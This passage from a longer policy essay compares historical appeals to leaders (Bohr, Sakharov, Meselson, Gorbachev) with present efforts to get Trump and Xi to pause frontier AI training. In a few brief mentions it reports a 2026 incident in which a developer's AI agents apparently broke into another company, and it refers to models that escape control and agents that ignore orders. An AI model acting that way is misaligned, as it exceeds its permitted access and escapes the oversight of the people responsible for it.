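A pledge that depends on others is hard to arrange in the days after an incident, when company leaders are willing to act but have no agreement in front of them. Campaigners and staff could write one in advance, naming the companies that have to join, the training runs that would stop, who would check compliance, and when the offer expires. They could then ask each chief executive to sign it privately, with the signatures kept sealed until every company on the list had signed.

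## Asking one's own head of state

Company heads hesitate to stop because they do not know whether their rivals will. A president can remove that worry about domestic rivals by ordering every developer in the country to stop, and whoever makes the appeal has to persuade one person instead of several. Three scientists took comparable requests about weapons to the leaders they worked for, in 1944, 1961 and 1969, and only the last got what he asked for.

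### Bohr, Sakharov and Meselson

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and soon learned that Britain and the United States were building an atomic bomb. He expected an arms race with the Soviet Union after the war, and wanted Roosevelt to approach Stalin about controlling the weapon before anyone had used it. He did not ask Britain or the United States to stop building it.

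John Anderson, the British minister in charge of the project, backed Bohr, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Roosevelt was interested and sent an encouraging message to London through Bohr. Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly. Lord Cherwell, the prime minister's scientific adviser, had not prepared Churchill for it, and the two men started bickering, so Bohr could hardly speak. In August Bohr had a long talk with Roosevelt and left full of hope.

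The next month Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note that turned him down. The text, in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejects "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and orders enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaks nothing, "particularly to the Russians". This misstated Bohr's proposal, which was to approach Stalin confidentially first and explain publicly only if the two sides could agree. Churchill also distrusted Bohr. He complained to Cherwell that Bohr was writing to a physicist in Russia and had discussed the secret with Frankfurter, the friend who had helped him reach the president. The suspicion passed, but Bohr never regained his access to Roosevelt, who died in April 1945.

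Churchill changed his mind about atomic weapons when the right person spoke to him. Cherwell helped persuade him to back the bomb in August 1941, according to the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*. Bohr needed Cherwell's help in 1944 but did not get it.

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had no such allies. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists that the Soviet Union would resume testing after a pause of nearly three years. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans more and would endanger the disarmament talks. Khrushchev put the note in his pocket, and at the meal afterwards he told everyone there that Sakharov should leave foreign policy to the people who understood it. Tests resumed on 1 September, and Sakharov went on to help design the largest bomb ever exploded.

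Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, tried to end the American biological weapons programme. While working for the US arms control agency in 1963, he asked an officer why the army wanted such weapons, and the officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason to get rid of them, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and a cheap way to kill a city's population would mainly help countries without them.

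In 1967 Meselson helped bring President Johnson a petition from about 5,000 scientists, but Johnson did not change the policy. When Richard Nixon took office in 1969, his national security adviser was Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard. In May, at the defence secretary's request, the administration began a review of chemical and biological weapons, and Meselson wrote papers for Kissinger during the review. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the army later destroyed its stocks.

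| | Bohr, 1944 | Sakharov, 1961 | Meselson, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Approach Stalin about controlling the bomb | Do not resume nuclear tests | Give up biological weapons |
| Ally close to the leader | Frankfurter with Roosevelt; Anderson with Churchill, but not Cherwell | None | Kissinger |
| Official review | None | None; Khrushchev had decided | Under way since May |
| Military value | Very high | High | Doubtful |
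| Cost of agreeing | Possibly the Western lead | New weapon designs and a show of strength | Small, as nuclear weapons remained |
| Did a rival have to agree? | Yes | No; the Americans were not testing either | No |
| Answer | No | No | Yes |

Meselson had every condition in his favour, so the table cannot show which of them mattered most. The scientists' other attempts give some indication. Meselson's 1967 petition failed when he had no friend close to the president and no policy review to contribute to, although the president was also different. Sakharov tried again in 1962, when by his own account he suggested to the minister for nuclear weapons a treaty that would still allow underground tests. Khrushchev signed one in 1963. Sakharov may have had little to do with it, since the idea was an old American one and the Cuban missile crisis had intervened, but Khrushchev did accept a more limited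 version of what he had earlier refused.

Nixon had other reasons too, and his government was already looking for good arguments when Meselson supplied them. In 1968 nerve gas from an army test site in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep, Congress was asking questions, and protests against the Vietnam War made a gesture towards peace attractive.

### The same conditions applied to AI

An appeal to an American president about AI can meet some of these conditions, but not the ones that made biological weapons easy to give up.

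Some of President Trump's senior officials worry about AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, fears that AI-led cyberattacks could disrupt the banks, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, has pushed for more scrutiny. A White House team spent months preparing an executive order that would have put new models through an extended government review, but Trump scrapped it in May 2026. Wiles told others that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had talked him out of it in a last-minute call, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. Wiles and Bessent then persuaded Trump to sign a slimmer version.

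Sympathetic advisers and months of staff work saved only part of the order, because an opponent could telephone the president at the end. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, but they had to argue for it at a formal meeting of the National Security Council. Supporters of a future AI order would do well to ask for a similar meeting that includes Sacks.

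AI's value is a bigger obstacle. Officials in 1969 had good reason to doubt that biological weapons would be very useful in war, because these weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. Trump has no such doubts about AI, and said in September that "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026).

He also has economic reasons. Firms at the heart of the AI boom produced more than half of the S&P 500's rise over six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI*. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, or about $2.5 trillion, while investors worried about tighter rules, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. A one-day fall is a poor measure of what a pause would cost, but a president notices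 it immediately and may never learn of an accident that a pause prevented.

An appeal could still target a part of AI whose value is doubtful. An army cannot rely on agents that ignore orders, just as it cannot rely on germs that drift back onto its own troops. A president gives up less by halting further training of models that have escaped control, until their developer can contain them, than by halting frontier AI altogether.

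Nixon could renounce biological weapons without waiting for Moscow to agree, because American nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack even if the Soviet Union kept developing its own germ weapons, which it did in a huge secret programme. Trump has no equivalent fallback if China overtakes the United States in AI. He told CBS that he did not want rules to put the country in "a deep second position", according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). A request for a long halt will therefore probably fail unless it includes China. Requests for better security or safety testing need not wait for China's agreement, because they would reduce the American lead by less.

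### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden did not impose the moratorium that the open letter of March 2023 had called for. He met company heads and researchers, obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July, and signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The order required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any known model had used at the time, and to share the results of safety tests, but it did not require anyone to stop.

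Some of Biden's worries about AI came from outside his briefings. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given him more to worry about.

Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. It had lasted less than 15 months. Companies no longer had to test their models or tell officials about them, though they could still choose to.

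Nixon's decision outlived his presidency because the army destroyed its biological weapons, part of its main research site became a cancer laboratory, and the United States ratified a treaty banning them in 1975. A later president who wanted the weapons back would have had to rebuild the programme and break the treaty. An order to pause AI training would be far easier to undo, because the chips and the staff would still be there when a successor cancelled it. If Trump signed one in December 2026, he could withdraw it at any time, and a successor would be able to cancel it by January 2029 at the latest.

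### From "stifle" to "reasonable"

Trump has mostly tried to remove obstacles to AI. In November 2025 he urged Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us" (Sullivan, 2025, *Trump urges US Congress to block state AI rules*). When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump said people were "bringing up things that won't happen". A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*).

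On 29 September Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI and hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. None of these measures obliges a company to stop training.

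Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, and that Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Most of the companies were already doing much of what they agreed to. The accord's main value for a future appeal may be a sentence acknowledging that the government could later turn these commitments into law.

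Trump has restricted AI despite his talk of not stifling it. His administration cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking it each week to approve new users of their most advanced models, an arrangement that the October analysis in Hindustan Times calls "a licensing regime in all but name". Janet Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future, a right-leaning advocacy group, says in the same article that the White House wants to avoid a big rule book that the next administration could misuse. If she is right, Trump may be more willing to grant a request for a specific order than a request for a general rule.

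His tone softened in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS. After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, later that month, he said he was open to "reasonable" regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026). He did not say which ones. At the summit in China, he had just opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (*'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

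The change is smaller than it sounds, because when he dismissed the warnings in September, he had also said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that."

### Who or what moved Trump

The best-supported explanation is opposition from Sacks and the company heads. Besides the call in May, there was a dispute in August over Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American brokers. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk separately told Trump they disliked it, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might dominate it, and he did not agree to set it up. Reporters' sources for both events were anonymous, and some may have wanted to blame Sacks for their own defeat. But in each case they identified the plan, who objected to it and what Trump then did, and no one has given that much detail for the other explanations.

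Incidents clearly alarmed Trump's officials. According to the Hindustan Times report on the White House dispute, one official called Anthropic's Mythos model a "red flashing light", and the July attack on Hugging Face added to the officials' fears. But they had little success convincing Trump that AI has serious drawbacks. He suggested further controls after the attack, then rejected calls for regulation in September, so any effect the attack had on him did not last.

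Voters had little visible effect on Trump before the election. Nearly eight in ten Americans wanted powerful AI slowed or halted, and Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned candidates that unqualified support for more data centres was "a losing position". Trump kept calling the fears a hoax. He softened within days of his party's defeat, which suggests that the result mattered, but he has not said that it changed his mind. From January he will need Democratic votes to pass laws. He has also responded to AI's unpopularity by trying to rename it. In late November he said that the financial regulator would make "super intelligence" a mandatory term, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

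Trump made his remark to CBS more than a week before he met Xi, so the meeting cannot have prompted it. Xi may have influenced what came later. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November but gave no details.

Explanations based on Trump's motives are mostly conjecture. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who campaigns for AI safety, thinks Trump is "really worried about the financial impacts" of slowing down, according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026). That fits Trump's own words about trillions of dollars. Others point to donations from Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million to Trump and his affiliated organisations, and from Huang, who contributed to the new White House ballroom. But Brockman's company publicly favours a slower pace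 and Huang opposes one, so the donations do not clearly explain the policy. Some people have also warned Trump that an AI attack on the financial system could wipe out his own bank accounts, but there is no sign yet that this worked.

### Choosing whom to approach

A private briefing suits a leader who has not yet taken a position, because he can agree without appearing to give way. Sakharov wrote to Khrushchev privately, but Khrushchev had just announced his decision to a room full of people and would have had to reverse it in front of them. The request also has to stay clear when other people repeat it. Oppenheimer thought even wise men could easily fail to understand Bohr, and Roosevelt and Churchill rejected something Bohr had never proposed. Anyone who gets a meeting should leave behind one sentence specifying which work should stop, for how long, and who can order it.

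Few people will get a meeting with the head of state, and even those who could are often better off approaching an adviser. Kissinger could read Meselson's papers over several months and raise them when the decision came. Bessent and Wiles were close enough to Trump to save part of their order after Sacks had persuaded him to drop it. But an adviser may leave or lose influence. The national cyber director was among those pressing for more scrutiny in September, but by late November Trump had replaced the director after a series of technology outages. The other side can lose people too, and Huang had resigned from Nvidia by then. Briefing two or three advisers is safer than depending on one.

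Congress works more slowly than the president, and Trump could veto a bill, which would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to become law. But a law stays in force when the president changes. The parties may agree on enough to start, since members of both have introduced bills to tighten the rules, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that AI needs "some guardrails".

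Public opinion works best on politicians who still need votes. Trump cannot stand for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than other Republicans do. Mike Rogers, whom he endorsed for a Senate seat in Michigan, broke with him before the election and said "we must slow down development of AI". But much of the public anger is about data centres and the land, water and electricity they use. If one town keeps a data centre out, the company may just build it in another and continue its training runs there, so campaigners who want training to stop need to ask candidates about that specifically.

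These approaches can interfere with one another. Amodei has campaigned in public for a slower pace, and at the White House lunch in September he sat near the end of the table, while Huang and Musk sat beside the president. A scientist with a real chance of a private meeting may want to have that meeting before signing an open letter, but someone without that chance loses nothing by writing to a senator and a newspaper on the same day.

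## Asking a foreign head of state

An American president who fears that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow their AI development could ask China's leader, Xi Jinping, to slow down too. Xi may suspect that foreigners want China to fall behind, and he could falsely claim that work has stopped. The American and British governments faced both problems in 1990, when they asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to end a secret biological weapons programme.

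### Gorbachev and Biopreparat

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but kept developing them. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that Soviet scientists were developing plague bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. Western analysts had long suspected a programme, and Pasechnik gave them an insider's account of it.

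On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest to Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. President George H. W. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev in early June, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, did so a few days later. Gorbachev admitted nothing to either. Both governments kept the dispute out of the newspapers because they wanted Gorbachev to stay in power and were negotiating important arms treaties with him.

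This private pressure got inspectors into the country. In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat institutes, where their hosts kept some rooms closed and insisted that all the work was defensive. At Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, an employee told the British inspector David Kelly that staff were working with smallpox, although international rules allowed only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta to keep the virus. More senior staff denied it, and the denials continued until the Soviet Union broke up that December.

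Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, was much more open. Early in 1992 he admitted to Bush that the programme had existed, and on 11 April he signed a decree banning any work that broke the treaty. Yeltsin could blame his predecessors, and he wanted Western aid. He also had a personal reason to distrust the army. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people and the authorities blamed infected meat.

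That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's sites. Western teams visited several civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited Pfizer drug plants and other sites in return. The three governments then failed to agree on how to inspect military laboratories, and the visits ended. Western inspectors never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories. In 2024 the US government still judged that Russia had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

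It is hard to say how much work the requests stopped. Russia said in 1992 that it had halved the staff of its military biological research and cut the budget by 30%, but the Russian state was nearly bankrupt, so the programme would probably have shrunk anyway. The pressure produced visits, an admission and a decree, but no proof that the work had ended.

### What Gorbachev knew

Gorbachev almost certainly knew about the programme when he met Bush and Thatcher. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes a memo that Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry, sent Gorbachev the day after the ambassadors' visit. Zaikov acknowledged past weapons work but made it sound smaller and closer to being over than it was. Chernyaev later said that Gorbachev had wanted to end the programme and that the officials in charge had misled him.

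Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who emigrated to the United States in 1992, gives a less flattering account in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He recalls that Gorbachev approved a generous five-year plan for the programme in the 1980s. Alibek also says that he drafted an order in 1990 to end Biopreparat's weapons work, and that his superior added a paragraph telling Biopreparat to keep its factories ready to resume production before Gorbachev signed it. If Alibek's memory is accurate, Gorbachev did order a halt, but an official responsible for carrying it out had already weakened it.

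Gorbachev also had reason to fear a confrontation with these officials. In August 1991 the defence minister, the head of the KGB and a senior official from the arms industry helped to lead a coup against him. He could probably have closed a few institutes, but ending the whole programme would have required him to rely on men who wanted it to continue and to admit that his country had been breaking a treaty for 15 years.

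A secret military AI project could put a foreign leader in the same position. If Xi ordered Alibaba to stop a training run, the company's staff and suppliers might notice if it disobeyed, but he might have to take a general's word about a military laboratory. Someone asking a leader to stop secret work could therefore also ask him to send an outsider to inspect the project before he replies. An offer to treat past work as closed would help too, since Yeltsin found it much easier to admit other people's violations than Gorbachev did to admit his own.

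### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

Gorbachev had more control over nuclear tests, which were hard to hide from him or from other countries. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing. Gorbachev invited the United States to do the same and extended the moratorium several times while he waited for it to join.

*Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista's history of how scientists influenced Soviet arms policy, traces the idea partly to private Americans. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington group led by a retired admiral, had proposed a joint halt beginning on the Hiroshima anniversary. Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who helped lead an international movement of doctors against nuclear war, had urged his Soviet contacts to stop first.

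President Ronald Reagan refused to join. His administration argued that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, that the Soviet Union had just finished its own series of tests, and that small explosions might escape detection.

Scientists from both countries tried to address the point about detection. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, supported an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The agreement let American seismologists place instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet officers objected, but the Americans began recording in July 1986. That month Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had helped arrange the project, joined other scientists at a meeting with Gorbachev and urged him to extend the moratorium. Gorbachev extended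 it in August.

The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, almost 19 months after it had stopped. The scientists had helped to persuade Gorbachev, who was already looking for ways to slow the arms race, but they had no influence over Reagan. Their instruments weakened one of his arguments, though, because Moscow had resisted foreign monitoring on its soil for decades. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. The United States stopped testing in 1992, after the Cold War had ended and Congress had insisted on it.

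Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing for 19 months while the United States carried on, which is the worst outcome for a player in the assurance game described earlier. He could do this because the Soviet Union still had thousands of tested warheads. A country that stops training AI models also keeps the ones it has, but they may be badly out of date after 19 months. A Chinese leader who paused alone would therefore probably end the pause sooner than Gorbachev did.

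### Public criticism from abroad

Bush and Thatcher chose to press Gorbachev in private. Research on human rights gives some idea of what happens when outsiders criticise a government publicly instead.

*Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) compares criticism of governments in 145 countries by the United Nations, Amnesty International and the Western press from 1975 to 2000 with each government's later conduct. Criticized governments often improved political rights, for example by holding better elections, but killings and torture by the state usually continued and sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton suggests that some leaders cannot control their police and soldiers, and that others use terror to cancel out the effects of a reform. The study controls for many differences between countries, but critics tend to choose governments whose conduct is already getting worse, so the criticism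 may look more harmful than it is.

The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. In a survey experiment in *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones told some Chinese participants about American criticism of women's rights in China and others about similar criticism from the African Union. Only the American criticism made people more satisfied with conditions in China. He also found that Chinese state media sometimes publicise foreign criticism rather than censoring it, particularly when it comes from a rival and looks like an attack on the nation.

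Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found something similar among governments in 2018. They studied the United Nations' regular reviews of every member's human rights record, in which other members recommend improvements. Governments were more willing to accept recommendations from their geopolitical partners. Partners may make gentler requests, so Terman and Voeten tried to account for how demanding each recommendation was.

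Some of this evidence applies to AI. An American senator who publicly accuses Xi of recklessness will probably make it easier for him to refuse, and a government under pressure might stop the training that foreigners can see while expanding its secret training. But a request to slow AI differs from a demand to end torture because the country making it can promise to slow down too. A ruler who gives up torture loses a tool against his opponents at home, and foreign critics offer him nothing in return. None of these studies examined private requests, so they are better evidence against public scolding by a rival than against asking at all.

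### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). The talks achieved little, though the two countries' presidents have since agreed on a few things.

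| Meeting | What they agreed about AI | Who reported it | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Each government's summary of the meeting |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments should hold talks on AI | US officials, then China's foreign ministry | A ministry briefing four days after the visit, but not China's summary of the leaders' main talks |
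| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | A White House fact sheet and a Chinese statement |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should take part in major military decisions that involve AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television | None |

The agreement between Xi and Joe Biden in Lima is the clearest of the four. It covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and both governments described it in nearly the same words. They gave up almost nothing by agreeing, since neither was known to be planning to let a computer make that decision. Little further cooperation followed over the next 18 months, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

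After the Beijing summit in May, reporters asked Trump what kind of guardrails he had discussed with Xi. "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," he replied, as quoted in The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying the two countries would work to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the main talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers Taiwan, trade and Ukraine but does not mention AI. On 19 May a ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue.

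In September the governments put more in writing. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two points. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

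Neither government has said when it would have to use the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. The July attack on Hugging Face would be a useful test case. It showed that a frontier developer could lose control of its agents, which another government would want to know. But because OpenAI's agents broke into another American company, Washington might have said that the incident did not concern Beijing.

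Bessent suggested on 10 November that the dialogue might become more practical. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer had recommended something similar in May, which would let the countries discuss how to organise a test but not share the prompts that make a model reveal dangerous information. Better tests could give both leaders earlier warning of a dangerous model, though they would not oblige either leader to stop training it.

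### The promise made in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

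In the same sentence, Bessent described the agreement as covering every military decision and as covering major actions. These are different promises. An agreement on every military decision would apply to a drone choosing its own route or a ship's automatic defences shooting down a missile, while much of what armies already automate could continue if the agreement covers only major actions.

VOA reported that the agreement does not appear in any of the written statements, so a Chinese general who wanted to know what his government had promised would have no text to consult. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific.

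TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research group in Washington, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the rules clearly specify which decisions people must make. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's plan is unlikely to stop it, despite being involved in the decision.

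The agreement may still be useful. Diplomats can try to turn a sentence from the two presidents' talks into rules, and either country would face some embarrassment if it openly rejected the agreement. But the leaders gave up very little by making it. US military policy already required human judgement over the use of force, and the United States is still expanding its autonomous forces. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

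Neither president agreed to slow AI development. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He said of the race, "We must stay ahead", and argued that strong American laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

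### What Xi and Putin say they want

Xi has spoken about the dangers of AI more seriously than Trump has. At the White House in September, he said both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Trump had posted hours earlier that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

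The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the talks that followed, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), supports Trump on one point. Xi called for the two countries to discuss AI's risks and jointly prevent its misuse, but did not propose limits on development. He also said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which an American official may well hear as a complaint about chip controls.

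Xi's foreign minister, Wang Yi, took the same position on 23 October. He wanted China and the United States to develop AI as well as govern it, and to discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi had told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and had called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. An appeal to Xi can quote these words, but not as support for a pause, which he has not publicly proposed.

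Another reason for Xi to hesitate is that if both countries paused for a year, the United States would probably still be ahead. Trump could present the pause at home as protecting the American lead, while Xi would have to explain why he had agreed to stay second. A pause would be easier for Xi to accept if China received something in return, and China has most consistently asked for chips.

Singer thinks the United States should not relax its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. China could keep the chips and drop the promises. More chips would also help Chinese developers catch up, which would make a pause harder for Trump to accept. Supporters of a deal could reply that China has little reason to accept limits while the United States is already restricting it. Lower tariffs or access to medical uses of AI might be safer to offer. American chips are also less attractive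 to Beijing than they were. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because the government wants them to use Chinese ones.

Vladimir Putin has shown less interest in limits. He said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in 2023 that a ban would be pointless because development would continue elsewhere. Russia was one of three countries to vote against a 2024 United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported. It has not joined the United States, Britain, France and China in promising that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Putin met Trump and Xi together in Shenzhen, but Bessent attributed the agreement on military decisions only to Trump and Xi.

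Russian companies are well behind the frontier, so a pause in training the most capable models could probably begin without Putin. But an agreement on autonomous weapons could not achieve much without him, because Russia is using drones in its war against Ukraine and has a strong reason to make them less dependent on radio links that Ukraine can jam.

### Scientists and the United Nations

Governments have also heard from scientists on both sides of the rivalry. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval.

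These researchers agreed on much more than their governments have, but they could not bind anyone. The seismologists of 1986 had Velikhov, who could take a proposal to Gorbachev and defend it against the generals. Yao may come closest to that kind of access in China. Xi sent him a personal letter in 2024, but it praised his teaching and was not about AI safety. There is no public evidence that Xi has taken up the red lines.

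In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. It left the details to governments, which made it easier for people with different worries to sign. But no official had to accept or reject a particular limit, so governments could ignore the deadline without appearing to refuse anything.

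António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, has made several requests to the same governments. Geo News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026) reports that in Geneva in July 2026 he asked for shared ways to evaluate and verify risks and for a legal ban on autonomous weapons. At the UN General Assembly in September, he asked the countries with the most advanced AI to share information about dangers and cooperate on testing, and called for "responsible pacing", as ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports. Trump told the assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

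On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to establish a framework for managing AI risks by next year, backed by independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that by the close of the summit, he and his hosts were asking governments only to "begin discussions" on a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the request. The next United Nations dialogue on AI governance is in New York in May 2027.

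A secretary-general cannot order a halt or promise that a rival country will halt too. He can give smaller countries a way to press the larger ones, and Xi may find it easier to agree with him than with an American president. Research on foreign criticism suggests that who makes the appeal matters. But the United States can block a binding decision in the Security Council, and the General Assembly cannot compel its members to stop training a model.

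Some governments are trying to gain influence by controlling access to their markets. President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before selling in a market. A company might give up sales in one small country much more readily than in the whole European Union.

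### What leaders have accepted so far

Leaders have mostly accepted requests that were narrow, applied to both sides and required them to give up little. Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither leader wanted to give to AI. Xi and Trump agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to limit the training of more capable models or to accept outside inspection. Before the September summit, Trump ruled out negotiating limits on AI development. After Shenzhen, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reported, but neither leader has publicly named a limit on development that he would accept.

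Gorbachev and Yeltsin are partial exceptions. Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing although the United States did not, but he could resume whenever he liked. Yeltsin banned his country's biological weapons programme without asking the United States to do the same, since it had given up its own in 1969, but the Russian army kept its laboratories closed to outsiders. A leader may therefore agree to something large if it is easy to reverse, or if the people responsible for carrying it out can quietly avoid doing so. Neither kind of commitment would be enough for a lasting halt to AI development.

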